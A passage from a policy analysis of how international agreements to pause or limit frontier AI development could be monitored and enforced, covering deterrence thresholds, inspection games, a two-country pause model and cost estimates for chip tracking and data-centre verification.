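Most of the saving comes from raising a trivial penalty to a moderate one. Raising P from 0.5 to 3 saves $2.2 billion a year, while raising it from 8 to 18 saves less than $0.25 billion.

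However, members of an AI agreement can't always make P large. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a fine can't exceed the offender's wealth, and offenders whose wealth is less than the harm they cause are under-deterred. A penalty on a state is limited to what the other members can take away from it. They could stop selling AI chips to a country that imports them, but a country that makes its own would lose much less.

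The other members must also be willing to carry out the threat after finding a violation. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that pause AI development, where the only penalty for a secret advance is that the other country resumes racing. The other country will do so only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the extra cost and danger. In Gan's example, the position is worth 1.2 and the cost and danger come to 0.8, so the threat is credible. It would not be credible if the race were so dangerous that the other country preferred to wait, which is also when the two countries most need an agreement.

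Harsh penalties have another drawback that the threshold formula leaves out. Stigler points out that if a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. If an AI agreement expelled any state that exceeded its training limit by 1%, a state that had already gone slightly over would have no reason to stop there. Penalties should therefore rise with the size of the violation, so the penalty for a small one has to be well below the maximum.

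Becker also mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. Governments could be even more reluctant to declare an ally in violation if they then had to cut off its chip supply. If so, a larger P would make them less likely to impose it, and the members would gain nothing from the increase.

Becker reports two early studies of seven kinds of serious crime in American states. Both generally found that raising the chance of conviction reduced offences more than a proportional increase in punishment did. This is weak evidence about governments, which have more time to weigh their choices than most criminals do. Still, it gives some reason to prefer a moderate penalty with a fair chance of detection over an extreme penalty with a tiny chance of detection.

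### Inspectors who cannot commit themselves

The calculations above assume that states know how likely detection is and that inspectors maintain that level. But if monitoring deters all cheating, inspectors find nothing, and members have a reason to stop paying for inspections. Inspection games model this problem. According to Avenhaus, serious work on them began in the early 1960s, when the American arms control agency commissioned studies of how to inspect disarmament agreements.

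Suppose an inspection costs c = 1 and, if there is a violation, avoids harm worth b = 20. If states violated the agreement 10% of the time, the average inspection would avoid harm worth 2, so the inspector would inspect every time. States would then stop cheating, and the inspector would stop inspecting because it would be a waste of money. States would then start cheating again. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably, with states violating the agreement just often enough to make an inspection worth its cost, which is c/b, or 5% of the time.

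The size of the penalty doesn't affect how often states violate. If an inspection always finds a violation, the inspector visits with probability g/(g + P), which is 40% when a state would gain g = 2 from an undetected violation and lose P = 3 from a detected one. If P rises to 8, the inspector needs to visit only 20% of the time, which saves money, but states still violate 5% of the time. To reduce violations, the members would have to make inspections cheaper or carry them out early enough to prevent more of the harm.

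Avenhaus applies a version of this game to ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. In 1997, the city treasurer complained that the inspectors collected only about half as much in fines as they cost. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector cares about revenue, so b is the fine rather than the harm avoided, and fines should exactly cover the cost of inspections. Avenhaus suggests that they fell short partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away. Even so, the treasurer was using the wrong measure, because the inspectors would collect no fines if the system worked perfectly and every passenger paid.

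Stigler had a similar complaint about enforcement agencies. The Federal Trade Commission reported that in fiscal year 1966 it inspected 12,625 plants for the labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases, at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overheads. These figures don't show whether it should have inspected more plants or fewer. If an AI inspectorate reported only the number of sites visited and violations found, its members couldn't judge whether it was doing too much inspection or too little.

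An inspector does much better if it can commit to a plan in advance. If the inspector in the example above commits to visiting just over 40% of the time, states have no reason to cheat, and inspections cost an average of 0.4 for each occasion on which a state might cheat. Without commitment, inspections and violations together cost an average of 1. Commitment requires the inspector to keep making visits even though it expects to find nothing, and states have to believe that it will.

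*Compliance Quantified*, a book by Avenhaus and Morton Canty, devotes a chapter, "Inspector Leadership", to this idea. The chapter starts from the observation that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which they cheat at a steady rate. Avenhaus later showed that a credible announcement can secure compliance even when inspections sometimes raise false alarms. Without that commitment, full compliance is not stable when false alarms are possible, because inspecting an innocent state has a cost and no benefit.

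Nuclear inspectors have considered using the result. *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility* proposes using Avenhaus and Canty's model to adjust the number of random inspections at low-enriched uranium plants, on the grounds that unpredictable visits deter more than announced ones. Members of an AI agreement could commit to inspections by fixing the inspection budget for several years, or by using a lottery to choose sites so that nobody could quietly drop a visit.

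Flexibility can be better than commitment. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, study cases in which enforcement can repair the harm from a violation, so an enforcer may prefer to see how much non-compliance there is before responding. This approach could work for missed research payments, which a state can make up later, but it is much less suitable for a dangerous training run, because a late inspection may not undo the damage.

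### What happens as checking becomes more expensive?

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, simulated how users and developers of AI systems, not states, change their behaviour over time as they copy strategies that earn more. Analyses of inspection games normally look for a stable outcome instead. In the simulation, a user gains 4 from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Making a system safe lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, while the penalty for releasing an unsafe one lowers it by only 0.1. That penalty is too small to make safety worthwhile, so developers have a reason to be safe only if enough users check their systems and abandon the unsafe ones.

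When checking cost little, nearly all developers became safe. When each check cost 0.5, behaviour cycled. Users stopped checking once developers behaved well, developers then cut corners, and users started checking again. When each check cost 1 (a quarter of the benefit of a safe system), users at first adopted systems without checking. Developers took advantage, users gave up on AI systems, and developers remained unsafe.

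The exact monitoring cost at which cooperation collapses depends on how the players learn. In another version, players learned from their own trial and error, and developers kept cooperating at higher monitoring costs. In the base case, cooperation collapsed only when a check cost 2. When the players experimented more, 56% of developers were still safe at that cost.

Nobody has committed to keep checking when things are going well, which causes both the cycles at the middle cost and the 5% violation rate in the inspection game. But the simulation's users are only loosely comparable to states. A user who discovers that a product is unsafe can stop using it, while a state remains exposed to a rival's dangerous model after detecting it. The simulation also penalizes unsafe developers even when the user never checks, as if a regulator could detect them for free, whereas the members of an AI agreement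 would have to pay for that detection.

### What if nobody knows how large the harm is?

Nobody can estimate D for an AI agreement with much confidence. If the members care about average losses, they should use the average of the possible values rather than the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that free-riding costs $1 billion a year and a 10% chance that it costs $100 billion. The most likely value is below k = $2 billion, so members who used it would spend nothing on monitoring. The average is $10.9 billion, which justifies spending $3.4 billion a year.

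Errors in estimating D have a fairly small effect on the best level of spending, which depends on the logarithm of D. When k is $2 billion, doubling D raises the best spending by only $1.4 billion. But underestimating D can cost more than overestimating it by the same factor. If D is really $10 billion and the members act as if it were $100 billion, they lose $2.8 billion a year compared with the best policy. If they act as if it were $1 billion, they don't monitor at all and lose $4.8 billion a year. This favours some monitoring when the harm is uncertain, unless the set-up cost is large. Monitoring would also give the members better evidence about how common violations are, a benefit the model leaves out.

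### What if one violation could be catastrophic?

The cost model can handle a rare disaster if the members are willing to put a price on it. Suppose a violation could cause $10 trillion of damage, and without monitoring there is a 1% chance of this each year. D is then $100 billion a year. With k at $2 billion, the members should spend $7.8 billion, more than twice as much as when D was $10 billion. This would lower the yearly chance of disaster to 0.02%, or one in 5,000, and the members would accept the remaining risk.

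Some governments would refuse to put a price on a catastrophe that could kill most of their citizens. They could instead set a maximum acceptable risk and look for the cheapest way to stay below it. In this example, every tenfold reduction in risk costs another $4.6 billion a year, so a limit of one in 100,000 would cost $13.8 billion. The choice between these approaches is partly moral, and a more accurate estimate of k wouldn't settle it.

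A more serious problem is that the curve assumes more money can always reduce the risk further. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a verification system's detection probability is roughly that of its weakest part, because a cheating state will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If monitors had a 95% chance of detecting smuggled chips, a 90% chance of detecting forbidden training in a declared data centre and a 40% chance of detecting a hidden data centre, raising the first figure to 99% would add almost nothing, because the violator would build a hidden data centre. If nobody knows how to raise the 40%, spending more on the other checks has little value, and the remaining risk may be far higher than the cost model predicts. This argument assumes that all the routes are about equally practical for violators and that violators do not combine several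 small violations.

The deterrence threshold is also a poor standard when one violation could do so much damage. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a secret advance, but a state that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence can fail because a government might underestimate the chance of detection, or value a breakthrough more than its rivals realised. Where harm follows the weakest-link rule, members could lose everything the agreement was protecting because of one such mistake. In Gan's model, reducing a violator's chance of success to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring as reaching the deterrence threshold.

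The timing of inspections matters for the same reason. Avenhaus considers a facility that has an inspection at the end of each year that is certain to find any violation. If the penalty is greater than what a state could gain from a year of cheating, the annual inspection is enough to deter it, and extra inspections during the year only add costs. That would be a sensible way to audit research spending, but with training runs, a state that wasn't deterred could finish a dangerous model in the spring and use it long before the inspectors arrived.

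*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore sets a much higher standard than the cost model. Because governments have large resources, it recommends that verification and enforcement should make violations several orders of magnitude more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take more than 25 years, so the violator would have little to gain even if inspectors never found the run.

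## When will rival states pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating?

Rival states will pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating if the monitoring costs each state no more than that state gains from the agreement. The budget calculations so far treated the members as a group with shared interests, but rivals decide separately and either can refuse. Gan models this choice for two countries considering a pause in frontier AI development. The model has a minimum level of monitoring, below which cheating is worthwhile, and a maximum, above which at least one country would rather have no agreement. The countries can agree only while the minimum is below the maximum, which in the main example is true for less than 19 months.

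The model is meant to test proposals such as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2026. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI systems match top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres during the pause. The two governments are far from such an agreement. The AI dialogue and incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 have no verification mechanisms, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out.

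### What each country could gain or lose

One country is six months ahead of the other. Each can keep the pause or advance in secret. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4. They share control equally unless one achieves a breakout, a secret advance large enough to change the balance. A country's payoff is its chance of survival times the value it would have if it survived, minus what it spends.

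| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond in time (T) | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances (S) | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1.0, although a mutual pause would give each 1.5 more. Of that gain, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from spending less on development.

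In Gan's game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each country pays its monitoring bill in advance and then decides whether to comply, without knowing the other's decision. If monitoring exposes a secret advance early enough, the other country can restart its own programme, and both receive the race payoff. If the finding comes too late, the violator gets 3.2 and the other country gets 0.6.

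### The least monitoring that deters cheating

The response window, w, is the time the other country has to act before a secret advance becomes decisive. Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce against a country that was cheating. If findings arrive at random, the chance that none arrives within the window is exp(−mw). Cheating is then worth

exp(−mw)·T + (1 − exp(−mw))·R

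on average, while complying is worth C. The monitoring bill makes no difference to this choice because both countries have already paid it. A country does at least as well by complying when exp(−mw) is no greater than (C − R)/(T − R), which means that

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

With the payoffs above, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so the leader has 12 months to respond. The minimum is therefore 0.383/12, or 0.032 findings a month. That rate gives about a 32% chance of a finding within the 12 months, which is enough to deter cheating even though the average wait for a finding would be 31 months.

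The deterrence threshold g/(g + P) from the previous section gives the same answer. A state gains g = 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 if it cheats undetected and loses P = 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 if the other side detects it. The threshold is 0.7/2.2, or 32%.

### The most that both countries will pay

If each unit of m costs a country η, its payoff from a monitored pause is C − ηm. It will accept only if this is at least R, which it could get by refusing. The participation limit is therefore

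m ≤ (C − R) / η

Gan sets η at 27 for both countries, so the limit is 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. This is above the minimum of 0.032, so the two can agree at the start. Monitoring at the minimum rate costs each country 0.86, more than half of the 1.5 it gains from the pause.

Setting the two bounds equal gives the shortest response window at which agreement is possible, 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. With a shorter window, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for it.

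Two countries in this position would pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout, but not enough to make one likely to fail. At the deterrence threshold, a breakout would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries paid up to the participation limit, the most they were willing to pay, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take 0.25 findings a month and cost each country 6.7, more than four times its gain from the pause.

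### Why the time to respond shrinks

The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods that the leader developed first. In Gan's baseline, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. When the leader pauses, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so it takes 12 months to close a gap that the leader opened in six.

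The gap between the two countries stays fixed while both comply, but their stocks of chips keep growing. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a 24-month pause, each country could do research four times as fast as at the start. A follower that began to cheat then would reach the level at which the leader paused in 5.74 months, instead of the 12 it would have needed at the start. The catch-up time falls by only about half because diffusion does not speed up as compute grows.

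Monitoring costs more as the window shrinks. The table shows the minimum each country would have to pay, if neither will pay more than 1.50.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Bill per country | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
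| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

The window reaches its critical length of 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer renew the agreement. Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months.

Checking whether either side had released a better model would miss this, since neither had. A fixed deadline for detection also fails. If the treaty required inspectors to detect any violation within a year, and the follower began cheating at month 12, inspectors who found out ten months later would have met the deadline, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before they found out.

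The window shrinks only if compute keeps growing. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would keep the window from shrinking, but they would then have to monitor chip production too. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the last date for agreement would come earlier, at month 10.9.

The parties could also agree to a shorter pause. If both were due to restart after 12 months, a follower that began cheating at month 6 would need more than ten months to catch up, so it could narrow the gap but not overtake the leader before the restart. The parties could then negotiate another pause, though a follower that had cheated during the first would begin the second closer to the leader. A shorter pause removes only the follower's opportunity to overtake by cheating. The leader might also cheat, and the model simply assumes that the follower has 12 months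 to respond.

### What would make the agreement last longer?

Gan changes the assumptions one at a time to see how the last date for agreement moves.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the countries can agree |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
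| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The rivals are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

With monitoring at half price, the length of the pause (36 months in the example) sets the limit of 31.8 months. After that point, a violator would not have time to catch up before the scheduled restart, so the game no longer applies.

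Each month a government takes to restart shortens the agreement by about four months, because the response window shrinks by the length of the delay. A state could prepare for a restart, for example by keeping research teams together, but its rival might struggle to tell this from preparing to cheat.

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. In simulations of a 36-month pause, it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about 32%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table, which raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries then have slightly less reason to cheat and slightly more to spend on monitoring, and the shortest workable window falls from 6.9 months to 5.4. The 32% cut comes from simulations, but the 10% risk is an assumption, so the shorter window only illustrates the effect.

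Equal compute has the opposite effect. At the start, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up, well under the 6.9 months needed for an agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring lowers that requirement to 3.4 months and makes an agreement possible, but by the model's formula the agreement would last only about five months. Cheap monitoring therefore matters much more for an agreement between close rivals than for one in which one side is clearly ahead.

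The parties can also lengthen the window directly. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security at the leader's laboratories, extends the initial window from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter instead extends it to 13.5. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends a hundredfold slowdown for forbidden training runs. In the simplest version of the model, with constant speeds, slowing the follower's research by that factor would extend the window to only about 45 months, because the follower could still copy the leader's methods.

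Unequal stakes are a problem because the more reluctant country sets the limit. If the leader expects to win 60% of control in a race, the follower gains less from pausing and more from breaking out, and the last date falls to month 2.9. The leader could pay part of the follower's monitoring bill. But even if the two could spend their combined gain on monitoring, the date would move only to about month 6, because the payment comes before the follower decides whether to cheat and so doesn't reduce the temptation.

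A benefit that the follower receives only while it complies would be more useful. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a pact of this kind, in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can enforce itself, but when the rewards of being ahead are large, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is in a middle range.

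### Would the other country really respond?

The threat to restart is the only penalty in this model. It is credible with the payoffs above, because the other country gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting.

That result depends on the chance of surviving a race. The payoff table gives a race a 40% chance of catastrophe, but the figures in the AI Futures Project scenario, on which Gan bases the physical side of the model, imply an 80% chance for a race from the start of the pause. A country that restarted would recover half of the control over AI, worth 2, but would have only a 20% chance of surviving. The expected gain would therefore be 0.4, less than the extra 0.6 it would spend on development. The country would wait instead, and because the follower would know this, no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout.

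The threat becomes believable later, once safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous. At the scenario's risk levels, this takes 6.1 months, and nothing in the model protects the agreement until then. The two countries can then sustain the agreement until month 10.4, when the shrinking window makes monitoring too expensive.

A lower estimate of the danger doesn't help much. If unrestrained development by one country has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a race between the two has a 28% chance. The threat to restart is then immediately believable, but avoiding a race is worth less, so the countries will pay less for monitoring. They can agree only until month 0.1 at the baseline monitoring cost, and only until month 5.3 at half that cost.

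These results strongly support penalties that don't require anyone to restart a dangerous race. Suppose a violator also lost 0.5 in trade and chip imports, while the country imposing the penalty lost nothing. With the original payoffs, the detection probability needed for deterrence would fall from 32% to 26%, and the last date for agreement would move from month 18.9 to almost month 26. Such a penalty could also deter some violations during the months when the threat to restart the race isn't credible.

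### How far can the dates be trusted?

The formulas for the two bounds are sound given the assumptions, and a reader can check them by hand. The dates are much less reliable. Gan wrote the working paper alone and used an AI system to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code. The response windows come from that code and from the AI Futures Project's judgments about how far behind the follower is and how quickly it would catch up.

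The payoffs and the monitoring cost are also assumptions. Gan says the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The monitoring cost of 27 per unit seems very high relative to the other figures. At the start of the pause, each country pays 0.86 for monitoring and saves 0.6 on development. If that saving represented $300 billion, monitoring would cost each country about $430 billion.

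If monitoring cost a tenth as much, the countries could afford a far stricter standard. Reducing a breakout's chance of success to 5% would cost each of them 0.67 at the start, less than half the gain, and they could maintain this standard until about month 26. The model shows that the cost of monitoring can prevent an agreement, but it provides no evidence that the actual cost is that high. It also includes only money and other resources, not what inspections might reveal to a rival.

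A breakout may be worth less than the model assumes. The model counts the follower as the winner once it passes the leader's frozen frontier. But in the simulation, even if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. The breakout payoff of 3.2 therefore makes sense only if the follower could use its temporary lead for something decisive, such as a military advantage.

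The benefits of a pause depend on a similar assumption. The simulated chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 7% if the first country to reach the most advanced level can also end the danger from the other's programme, and 79% if the other programme runs to completion.

The game covers only one decision period, which may make the agreement look more durable than it is. Each calculation assumes that cooperation is worth 2.5, whatever happens in later periods. A government at month 12 that expected the agreement to collapse at month 19 would probably value cooperation at less than 2.5 and be willing to pay less for monitoring. But states that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other, which Gan notes could make agreement easier. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public. False alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain.

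An agreement that passes both tests can still fail. If each country expects the other to cheat, racing is the better choice for both, even after they have paid for monitoring. The two bounds show when cooperation is possible, but each government needs some other reason to believe that the other will cooperate.

### What other models say about monitoring

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion about timing, using a model of two competing firms that they think might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. For a middle range of risk, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough,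 because a longer one lets a cheating firm build a lasting lead. When the risk is low, the firms race regardless of the delay.

When the risk is high enough, however, the firms can keep to a safe pace no matter how long the delay. Both this model and Gan's imply that a dangerous enough race discourages retaliation, which is why Gan finds that extreme danger makes the threat to restart empty. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger also discourages the first violation, because a disaster would end the violator's profits too.

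The disagreement is about how risky it is to advance alone. That risk is 20% in the payoff table. If governments believed it was above 34%, a breakout would be worth less than 2.5 and neither country would want one, even without monitoring. Evidence that convinced both governments of the danger could therefore save a lot of money on inspections. But a government that believed its own scientists could avoid the danger would remain a threat.

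A modest improvement in monitoring could delay a pause if neither side has yet committed to one. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop development permanently and learn after a random delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long, both may race until disaster strikes. A shorter delay lets a firm wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When the firms trust each other moderately, this can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still. Gan's game doesn't have this problem because both countries decide at the same moment.

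Information about capabilities can also make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that race to deploy a dangerous technology. Each can spend more on safety, but this makes it less likely to win. The states compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but they cut safety drastically to get ahead if they learn that they are close. On balance, making capabilities public lowers the risk in the model unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

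Their model doesn't include an agreement that anyone could break, so it can't show whether monitoring deters cheating. But it suggests that if an agreement collapsed after a year of inspections, two rivals that had learned they were nearly equal might race harder than if they had never inspected each other. Inspections could reduce this risk by confirming whether each side was keeping to the limit without revealing how capable its AI models were.

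The models also differ on whether a large gap between rivals is reassuring. In Gan's model, a wider gap gives the leader more time to respond. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. Under intense hostility, a leader with plenty of time to respond to an attempt to catch up might still face a rival that deploys an unsafe system while behind.

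None of these models explains what monitoring costs or how that cost changes. *Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026) suggests that every limit on AI may have a breakdown point, a size below which governments can't find training runs. If better algorithms brought dangerous training runs closer to that size, η would rise during the pause while the response window shrank. The agreement would then end sooner than Gan's dates imply.

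### What changes with more than two states?

Gan's formulas suggest that larger groups will find it harder to agree. The state with the strongest temptation relative to its window sets the minimum level of monitoring, and the state that gains least for its money sets the maximum. If monitoring costs each member the same as before, a new member can only raise the minimum, lower the maximum or leave them unchanged.

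If a third state with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind it, joined the pause and then cheated, the others would have 4.4 months to respond. Deterring it would therefore take about 0.086 findings a month, which is above the limit of 0.056. Even if monitoring the third state added nothing to the total bill and all three states split that bill equally, the limit would rise to only 0.083. The two original members might do better to make a separate deal with the newcomer, or to restrict its supply of chips until they would have longer to respond.

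With more members, some can also avoid paying. In the two-country game, a refusal leads straight to a race, so each country is willing to spend up to its whole gain. A small state in a group of ten may expect the others to go ahead without it. If it could benefit from the safety of the pause without paying for inspections, it would pay nothing. Suppose all ten would each gain 1.5, but only two believe the agreement would collapse without their money. The group could then raise at most 3 for monitoring, not 15. Large states would end up paying most of the cost, much as Olson and Zeckhauser found for NATO defence spending.

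It is also less clear who would respond to a violation. Restarting a programme is expensive and dangerous, so each compliant state would prefer that another do it. A treaty could assign the response to one state in advance, but that state would still have to find it worthwhile when a violation occurred.

Little formal work covers more than two players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when self-interested countries would choose a moratorium on superintelligence, but it has only two players and leaves larger groups for future research. Fudenberg and Koh extend one result of *Racing to Ruin* to any number of firms. If every firm sees immediately when another stops, and all know that the last firm left would choose to stop, then the others stop too. This result depends on instant and perfect observation, which suggests that delays in observation do at least as much harm as additional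 players. Emery-Xu and colleagues, however, find that when states know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, each chooses less safety as more of them join the race.

### What if a state underpays instead of breaking out?

The time limits in Gan's model apply only to violations that can change the balance of power. A state that falls short on safety research saves money but doesn't overtake anyone, and growth in compute doesn't reduce the time other states have to notice.

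The temptation is also smaller. Suppose a state would gain 0.1 by skipping part of its research. If the others could credibly threaten to end the pause, and the state would lose 1.5 if they did, a detection probability of about 6% would deter it. But each of the others would also lose 1.5 by ending the pause, so nobody would believe the threat. They could more credibly threaten to withhold their own research results until the state caught up. If the state would lose 0.2 from that, deterring it would require a detection probability of 0.1/0.3, or 33%.

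That is almost the same as for a breakout, but it should be much cheaper to achieve. An annual audit would be enough, and if it missed a shortfall, the other states would lose some research rather than their strategic position. They could therefore set their monitoring budget by comparing costs and benefits, as in the previous section.

The exception is research that the pause depends on. If the follower matches the leader's safety research, the last date for agreement moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because less risk remains during cooperation. By Gan's figures, each percentage point of that risk moves the date by about two months. If the follower did less research than promised and the risk fell by only half as much, the agreement would run out about three months earlier, even though neither country had trained a forbidden model.

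## What drives the cost of monitoring AI development?

The cost of monitoring AI development depends mostly on how small a data centre or training run the members want to control. Part of the cost is fixed, because members design equipment and set up institutions only once. The rest grows with the number of chips, sites and states, and with how much certainty members demand. The models of rivalry between states simplify this by treating the price of monitoring as a given number. Published estimates for the main fixed items range from under $1 million to a few hundred million dollars. Inspectors' wages could come to $300 million a year if all the world's AI chips were in very large data centres, and to tens of billions if inspectors had to cover small ones too.

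### What members pay for once

The published cost estimates cover individual components rather than a complete monitoring system. One of the cheapest components checks where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. Even $12.5 million a year is only about 60 cents for each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses the same 2024 study as the first paper but gives a lower total of less than $1 million over several years. The difference hardly matters to a treaty budget, but neither estimate includes the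 stronger tamper-proofing that chips would need against a hostile government.

Another component records what goes in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It computes a short code, called a hash, for the data that passes through, so the operator can't later change its account of that data. Inspectors, who see only the hashes, pick some at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The operator would also have to store all the data for as long as the agreement required.

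The secure facility is probably the most expensive single item. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that rival states would build and guard together, where they could run checks on secret data that neither side can see. The closest published estimates are for a highly secure data centre that is not jointly run. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites figures from the research organisation RAND of $37–50 million for a small proof of concept and $277–345 million for a full-scale version. A joint facility would probably cost more, since each government would want to inspect every part that the other supplied. IFP also expects engineers to need a cluster worth tens of millions of dollars to build and test prototypes.

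These items add up to well under $1 billion, compared with the $10 billion set-up cost assumed in the earlier cost model. Installation could make up much of the difference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, puts the mid-2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,000 each. If fitting verification devices to existing data centres cost 1% of that per chip, which is only a guess, equipping all 20.2 million chips would cost about $6 billion.

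People may also be scarcer than money. Barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, even by what IFP calls optimistic measures. A government could fund ten times as many next year but would have trouble finding them.

### Three tasks that cost different amounts

Koopmanschap and Barten divide monitoring into three tasks: keeping declared sites compliant, tracking new chips and finding hidden capacity. For each task, they ask whether a compute threshold could be so low that the available methods no longer work.

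Inspectors have to establish that the chips at a declared site haven't done any forbidden work. Koopmanschap and Barten would put every AI chip in a monitored facility, with inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, and meters on the power supply and network. Inspectors would also re-run some of the declared work to see whether they got the same result. If doubts remained, the operator would switch the chips off.

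*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls one version of this "compute accounting". The operator logs what its chips have done, inspectors confirm as much of the log as they can, and the operator then has to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year, assuming as before that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Inspectors would have to account for 92% of that capacity to rule out a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than 99% to rule out one of 10²⁴ FLOP.

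A lower threshold therefore makes this task more demanding and adds more sites, but it remains possible because the inspectors know where the chips are and, in the worst case, can insist on a shutdown.

The cost of tracking new chips depends on how many chips there are and how many companies handle them. Counting chips at the factory is fairly easy, but following them afterwards is harder. Avellar and Grunewald describe how Nvidia's chips reach customers through server builders, a handful of large distributors and many small resellers around the world. They consider it infeasible to follow the paperwork for every chip and suggest tracing a random sample.

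They also suggest recalling chips at random. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, would choose serial numbers from a registry and give the owners a day or two to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. An owner who couldn't produce a chip would face an investigation. The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to recall for a 96% chance of choosing at least one missing chip, if the registry contained all 20.2 million.

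| Chips missing | Chips to recall | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,500 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 65,000 | 0.3% |
| 16 | 3.7 million | 18% |

Data centres already replace faulty chips routinely. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the world's data centres would replace about 91,000 a year, so recalls could detect the loss of 1,000 chips without much extra disruption. Detecting the loss of 16 would require recalling a fifth of the world's AI chips, which nobody would do.

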